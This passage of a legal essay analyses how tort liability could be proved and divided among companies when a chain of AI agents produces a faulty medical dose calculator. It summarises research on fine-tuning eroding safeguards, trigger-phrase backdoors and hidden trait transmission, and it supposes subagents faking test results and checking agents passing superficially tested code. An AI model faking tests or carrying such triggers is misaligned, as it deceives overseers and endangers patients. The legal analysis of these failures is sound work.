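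Two of these failures closely resemble what may have happened in the dose-calculator case. Sometimes an agent withheld information that another agent needed, and sometimes a checking agent approved work after a superficial test. For example, when a team of agents wrote a chess program, the checking agent confirmed that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

Since 2025, a company that sells teams of agents should have expected that one agent may leave out something another needs, and that a later check may miss the mistake. C is the most exposed because it designs the team. A is somewhat exposed if it trains its model to act as an orchestrator. But the study does not show how often today's commercial coding agents fail in these ways.

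The patient also has to identify a reasonable precaution. C could have had a subagent check the finished code against D's original request as well as the orchestrator's instructions. This check seems easy to add, but if it would have prevented only two of ten similar injuries, the patient faces the 20% problem again.

A controlled experiment could help more with cause in fact. In an invented example, C finds that its subagents fake a test result in 40% of jobs after seeing another subagent do so, and in 2% of jobs otherwise. If the jobs were otherwise alike, about 38 of every 40 fakes that followed an earlier one, or 95%, would not have happened without it. This is far above the 50% the law requires. A patient injured because a subagent faked the test of the dose function would still need a log showing that the subagent had seen an earlier fake, and evidence that C could have prevented this.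 In a real product, the true figure would be lower if subagents also cheated because they faced the same badly designed task, as they may.

### Experiments on fine-tuning

Developers have known about the side effects of fine-tuning for longer. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless training sets weakened the safeguards too, though less. Since then, a developer that sells a model for fine-tuning should have expected its customers to damage the safeguards by accident. This supports the duty to warn that B might claim under *Liriano*, unless B already knew of the danger.

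In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and the answers did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Another version behaved badly only when a question contained a trigger phrase, so tests without that phrase would have missed the problem.

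There is unusually good evidence on whether anyone could have foreseen that narrow training would change a model so broadly. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reported that before publication his team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, which those researchers found very surprising. A modifier sued over fine-tuning it did in 2024 could therefore argue convincingly that nobody expected this effect. A company that sold fine-tuned models professionally could not argue this a year later, though a hobbyist perhaps could.

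OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice in a single field, such as health, could have a similar effect, and that a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. B's medical examples might contain errors, and the repair takes so few examples that omitting it would be hard to justify.

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also preferred owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. A company that distils one model into another with the same base model therefore cannot rely on reading the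 training data to rule out an inherited flaw.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) used theory and experiments to show that design choices by the maker of a base model affect the products that other companies fine-tune from it, and that explanations can lose accuracy as one company passes them to the next. The first finding weakens any claim by A that B's training erased the effects of A's choices. The second gives A a reason to expect that C may misunderstand a warning that reaches it only through B.

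These studies make it foreseeable that B's training would change behaviour B was not trying to change, which supports a claim that B should have tested the model again on delegated work. They cannot show that B's training caused the omission, because none of them tested whether fine-tuning on medical answers makes an orchestrator leave safety requirements out of its instructions. To show causation, the patient still needs the side-by-side test of A's and B's models.

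### The dose-calculator case with dates

Suppose C began selling its agent in March 2026, and D used it and released the update on December 1. The patient claims that C should have appointed one subagent as safety lead.

In March, C could have read the fine-tuning experiments but not *Aligning AI Teams*. If C had sold a program that it could not change afterwards, the claim would depend on what C should have known in March, and C would have a good defence. But C runs the agent as a service and can update it, so the court could ask whether C should have added a safety lead by December 1, 18 days after *Aligning AI Teams* appeared. That is probably too soon for a careful company to have read the study, tested the change and released it to makers of medical software. C would have a much weaker defence if an update released the following summer caused the injury.

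The patient does not need any of these studies to sue D or E. Everyone in the industry knew long before March that AI systems make coding errors, and D knew that an error in this program could hurt someone.

C may also have known more than the published research showed. If its own tests in May had shown that its subagents skipped checks when working in teams, C would have had more than six months to act. OpenAI's count of its losses of control became public only through California's complaint, after Bonta had subpoenaed the company. The patient's lawyer would therefore do better to start with C's internal test results than with the academic literature.

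## Proving and dividing responsibility among several companies

C's internal test results might prove that C should have expected its agent to fail, but the patient must also prove that the failure caused this injury. Several agents worked on the calculator, the subagents ended when the task did, and C may have deleted the logs. People who would hold only the deployer liable see this difficulty as a reason to stop at D, since D's release of the faulty code is easy to prove. People who would hold every careless company in the chain liable reply that courts have for decades dealt with uncertain causes and divided losses among several defendants.

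### How doubts multiply

To prove that A's careless training caused the injury, the patient has to show that better training would have stopped the base model from dropping safety requirements, and that B's fine-tuning would not have brought the habit back. The patient also has to show that E's model would probably have used the right units if the orchestrator had mentioned patients, and that the wrong dose, rather than the patient's illness, did the damage. If each of these four links is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The whole claim then falls below the civil standard of more likely than not, even though each link meets it.

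Jurors seldom multiply probabilities, so a patient with four convincing links might win anyway. Gathering better evidence is safer. If experiments confirmed two of the links, the chance that all four hold would rise to 64%.

If no record shows which of four subagents wrote the faulty function, and all four are equally likely, there is a 25% chance that any given one did. When each subagent runs on a different company's model, the patient can therefore lose against every company, even though one of the subagents certainly wrote the function.

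An injury can have several causes in fact. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts decided that the ordinary test for cause in fact suits most cases with several alleged causes. If the patient would have been safe had E's model used the right units, and would also have been safe had D tested the doses, then both failures caused the injury and the patient does not have to choose between them.

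The ordinary test of causation fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the injury. Suppose two subagents each put a unit error into a different part of the calculator, and either error alone would have produced the same overdose. Each company could say that the injury would have happened without its model's mistake. Section 27 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, treats both errors as causes in such cases.

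### What investigators can learn from a log

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can find the source of a failure, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts labelled the component and the step responsible for each failure. Given complete records and the correct answer to the task, the best method that used only the records named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Rerunning the system to test suspected causes raised the accuracy for steps to only 33.3%.

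Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the same method found the right component 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. The missing inputs would matter a great deal to the patient because they include the orchestrator's message to E's model. A log of outputs alone would contain the faulty code but would not show whether anyone had told E's model about patients.

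Chen and colleagues compared models that are now out of date, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. But in October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still described language models' performance at this task as poor. Federal judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence, so they might exclude evidence from a tool that usually names the wrong step.

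Researchers also disagree about how to decide which agent caused a failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching the error and missed it. Suppose E's model confused the units despite clear instructions, and C's orchestrator, whose job included checking, accepted the code. Liao and colleagues would attribute the failure to E's model, while Chen and colleagues would attribute it to C's orchestrator.

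C and E could therefore each hire an honest expert who blames the other. A court does not have to choose between them, because the injury would not have happened without both mistakes. Even an expert who was right would have identified only the agent that erred, not the company responsible for it.

### Two hunters and three smokers

Courts sometimes make the defendants prove who caused the harm. In the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired towards their companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit his eye. Both hunters had been careless, but nobody could tell whose shot had hit the eye. The court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the shot was not his. Otherwise both might avoid liability, and an innocent man would get nothing because more than one person had been careless.

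Lawyers call this alternative liability, and nearly every state accepts some version of it. In the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Connecticut Interlocal Risk Management Agency v. Jackson* (2019), three teenagers explored an abandoned mill and each threw about five lit cigarette butts onto its wooden floor. The mill burned down, along with a town sewage line. The court adopted the rule on three conditions: every defendant was careless, the plaintiff sued everyone who could have caused the harm, and the defendants acted at about the same time and created the same kind of risk.

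The rule seems to fit the four subagents in that they worked at the same time on the same function. But the hunter who missed was still careless, while a company whose model wrote correct code may have done nothing wrong. The patient would have to prove that all four companies trained or tested their models carelessly, which means proving most of a separate negligence case against each one. If the orchestrator found one of the models through an open directory and nobody can identify its provider, the patient cannot sue everyone who might be responsible, so the rule does not apply.

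Alternative liability is more useful against A and B. In the earlier example, where each accounted for half of the omissions, the patient could lose against both. But if both companies were careless and one of them must have caused this omission, they are in much the same position as the hunters.

The Connecticut version might still fail because A and B trained their models months apart. Section 28(b) of the Restatement, as published by the American Law Institute, does not mention timing. It applies when the plaintiff sues all the careless parties, proves that at least one of them caused the harm, and has no reasonable way to prove which. The patient has a good argument under that wording.

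Alternative liability cannot solve the 20% problem, because it helps only when every possible explanation involves a careless defendant. In the 20% problem, the patient might have suffered the same injury even if A had run the missing tests.

### Paying by market share

The same court faced a harder case in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and a generation later she could not discover which one had made her mother's pills. She had sued only a few of them, so the rule from *Summers* did not apply.

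The court let Sindell proceed if she sued companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already been dismissed from the case because it started making DES only after Sindell was born. The dissenting judge objected that a company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in her injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused.

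Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks this rule suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models resemble one another, and some injuries will appear only years later. The rule would also give companies a reason to track where their products go, since a company with good records could prove that its model was not involved. Lior accepts that courts have been reluctant to use the rule for anything except DES.

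Courts' reluctance to divide liability by market share is a serious obstacle. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), people suing over shootings asked the New York Court of Appeals to divide liability among handgun makers this way. The court refused because guns are not interchangeable and the makers had not all behaved in the same way. Rostron's *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004) observes that courts have applied the rule to very few products because most products differ in how dangerous they are. It argues for extending proportional liability to products that are not identical.

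AI models differ in how often they make dangerous errors, so a developer's market share may not match its share of the risk. Suppose C's agent sends 60% of its coding jobs to a model that makes one dangerous unit error in 10,000 jobs, and 40% to a model that makes six. The safer model would make only 20% of the errors. If nobody knew which model had injured the patient, dividing the $1,000,000 by market share would charge the safer model's developer $600,000, while dividing it by risk would charge $200,000. Division by risk also rewards a company for making its model safer. It requires reliable error rates, which experts can measure by testing the models if the companies have kept the old versions.

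Dividing liability by market share would work better for copies of one model. Several hosting companies may run a downloadable model with the same weights, and an agent may use whichever host is cheapest at that minute. If the flaw is in the weights, every copy has the same flaw, as every DES pill did. The patient would still have to persuade a court that a hosting company sells a product, or that each host was careless in offering the model.

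### When the defendants hold the evidence

Courts can also infer fault from the accident itself. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which the *Summers* court relied on, a patient woke from surgery with an injury and could not know who had caused it. The court required everyone connected with the operation to explain what they had done. Patients injured by software also cannot know who caused the harm, and the companies hold the evidence. But the doctors and nurses in *Ybarra* were all treating the same patient, whereas A never knew that D's calculator existed. Courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* beyond medical treatment, so it offers patients limited help here, mainly against C, which designed the agents' interactions and stored the records.

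*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is a closer precedent for missing logs. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law required to warn that there was none. Nobody saw what happened. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's carelessness had caused the lack of evidence, and the court made the motel prove that it had not caused the deaths. If a careful company would have recorded its agents' handoffs and C did not, the patient could ask a court to make C prove that it did not cause the harm.

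That argument requires C to have been careless in not keeping records. Federal courts can also punish the loss of electronic evidence, but only if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it once it should have expected a lawsuit. If C's system routinely deleted the logs after thirty days and the injury came to light on day forty, C probably faces no penalty. If the patient's lawyer wrote on day twenty and C let the deletion go ahead, the judge can act to repair the damage to the patient's case. But the judge must find that C meant to keep the logs from the patient before telling jurors to presume that they would have hurt C. A legal duty to keep logs, which some of the earlier proposals would impose, would be much more useful than the threat of these penalties.

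### Relaxing the standard of proof

Ramakrishnan thinks people who worry about causation underestimate judges. Besides the inference from *Zuchowicz*, he points to the "heeding presumption". When a manufacturer fails to give a warning, the injured person can rarely prove that they would have obeyed it, so many courts presume that they would have. If A failed to warn B and C that fine-tuning makes the model worse at delegating, a court might presume that C would have acted on the warning.

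Ramakrishnan's most striking example is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A seaman disappeared overboard, and the captain did not turn back to search because nobody had seen the man for more than five hours. A search would probably have failed, but the court made the shipowner pay in full. Ramakrishnan explains that juries usually decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so when carelessness is obvious, judges can send a case to the jury despite weak evidence of causation. He speculates that strict liability might remove this flexibility and lead judges to dismiss more claims for lack of causation.

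Awarding full damages, as in *Gardner*, would overcorrect the 20% problem. If all ten patients recovered in full, A would pay $10 million for carelessness that caused $2 million of harm. If each recovered 20% of their loss, as under the lost-chance rule that Herbosch favours, A would pay $2 million. This gives A the right incentive, but the two patients whom tests would have saved get only a fifth of their loss, and the other eight get money for injuries that A's carelessness did not cause.

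The European Commission tried to write a relaxed standard into law with its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, which would have applied to claims based on fault. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the defendant disproved it. For systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

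In the dose-calculator case, this would have helped connect A's careless testing to the orchestrator's incomplete message. It would not have helped a patient who did not know which system produced the faulty code, because the claimant still had to link a particular system's output to the damage. The proposal also gave no percentage for "reasonably likely", and a court might have decided that 20% was too low.

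The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The patient loses little, since the product liability directive has its own presumptions. The withdrawal most affects claimants whose claims fall outside that directive, such as a business that loses money because someone used AI carelessly.

### Abandoning the search for causes

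*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) doubts that any of these methods will work once people and AI systems continually adapt to each other. Logs record what goes in and out of a system but not how it changes internally, and nobody can observe each party's true share of responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang expect lawyers to fight over substitutes, such as the number of edits each party made. For dangerous uses, they would therefore make developers and deployers strictly liable, with lower liability for companies that follow good safety practices. For common but less serious injuries, they suggest compensation funds like the American one for vaccine injuries.

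A fund would help the patient, who might have to prove only that the calculator gave the wrong dose. But a flat levy would charge careless companies as much as careful ones. To charge careless companies more, the levy would have to depend on each company's safety record, which would require some of the tracing that the fund was meant to avoid.

The law has never required exact shares of responsibility, although Mukherjee and Chang are right that they can't be calculated from any log. Juries already divide blame between a speeding driver and a badly designed road, and in *Summers* the court accepted that a jury may have to divide damages as best it can. Mukherjee and Chang's argument is more persuasive against claims that depend on events inside a model that keeps learning than against the patient's claim, which depends largely on a message, a piece of code and a missing test.

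### Dividing $1,000,000 when C is bankrupt

Suppose the patient proves that all five companies were at fault and contributed to the injury. The jury assigns 10% of the fault to A, 20% to B, 40% to C, 20% to D and 10% to E. C is bankrupt and pays nothing.

Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share, so the patient collects $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full $1,000,000. Some states instead reallocate a bankrupt company's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The solvent companies together have 60% of the fault, so A pays 10/60 of the loss and B pays 20/60.

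| Company | Share of fault | Several-only liability | D pays the patient in full, then the others repay their own shares | C's share reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $166,667 |
| B | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $333,333 |
| C | 40% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| D | 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 | $333,333 |
| E | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $166,667 |
| Patient receives | | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

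California uses a mixture. In an ordinary negligence case, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's loss were economic and $400,000 were pain and suffering, the patient would collect the $600,000 and 60% of the rest, for a total of $840,000.

Several-only liability is especially hard on people injured by chains of agents. In many of the states that use it, defendants can ask the jury to assign fault to a company that is not in the case. If poor records left the provider of another subagent unknown, and the defendants persuaded the jury to assign it 30% of the fault, the patient would lose a further $300,000 and the defendants would pay less.

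Lior would make companies jointly and severally liable if they shared control of an AI agent. The main objection is that a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay a bankrupt company's share. The Supreme Court of California took this objection seriously in a later DES case, *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). It held that companies paying by market share owe only their own shares, and refused to increase those shares to cover absent manufacturers.

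But a DES maker might have had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury, whereas here the jury found that all five companies contributed to it. Somebody has to bear C's $400,000, and the patient is the only one who did nothing wrong. Reallocation seems fairest because it pays the patient in full without leaving the whole shortfall with whichever company the patient happened to pursue. It is hardest to justify for E, which pays an extra $66,667 because of a company it may have known only as an automated customer.

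### Contribution and indemnity

A company that pays more than its share can usually demand the excess from the others. This claim, called contribution, does not require a contract. If D pays the patient $1,000,000 and the others owe D only their own shares, D recovers $400,000 from A, B and E and bears $600,000. If the state also reallocates C's share, D recovers $666,667 and bears $333,333.

To recover anything from A, D must show that A was liable to the patient. If the patient sued only D, D must prove which agent failed and why, and it faces the problem with the handoffs that Srinivasan describes. Joint and several liability therefore moves this task from the patient to the companies. That is a considerable improvement because D, unlike the patient, can demand records in its contracts before anything goes wrong.

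Companies can also agree in advance who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to repay someone for a claim against them, and unlike contribution it can cover the whole amount. Many courts enforce a promise to cover another company's own carelessness only if the contract states this clearly. Since 2023 several large AI companies have promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but a promise limited to copyright does not protect D when a patient sues over a wrong dose.

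An indemnity protects a company only if the company that gave it can pay. Suppose A's terms require B to repay A for any claim, and B's terms require C to do the same for B. Under reallocation, A pays the patient $166,667 and recovers it from B. B has then paid $500,000 in total, although it had only 20% of the fault, and C's promise to repay B is almost worthless because C is bankrupt. B could have protected itself by requiring C to carry insurance that covers injuries caused by AI.
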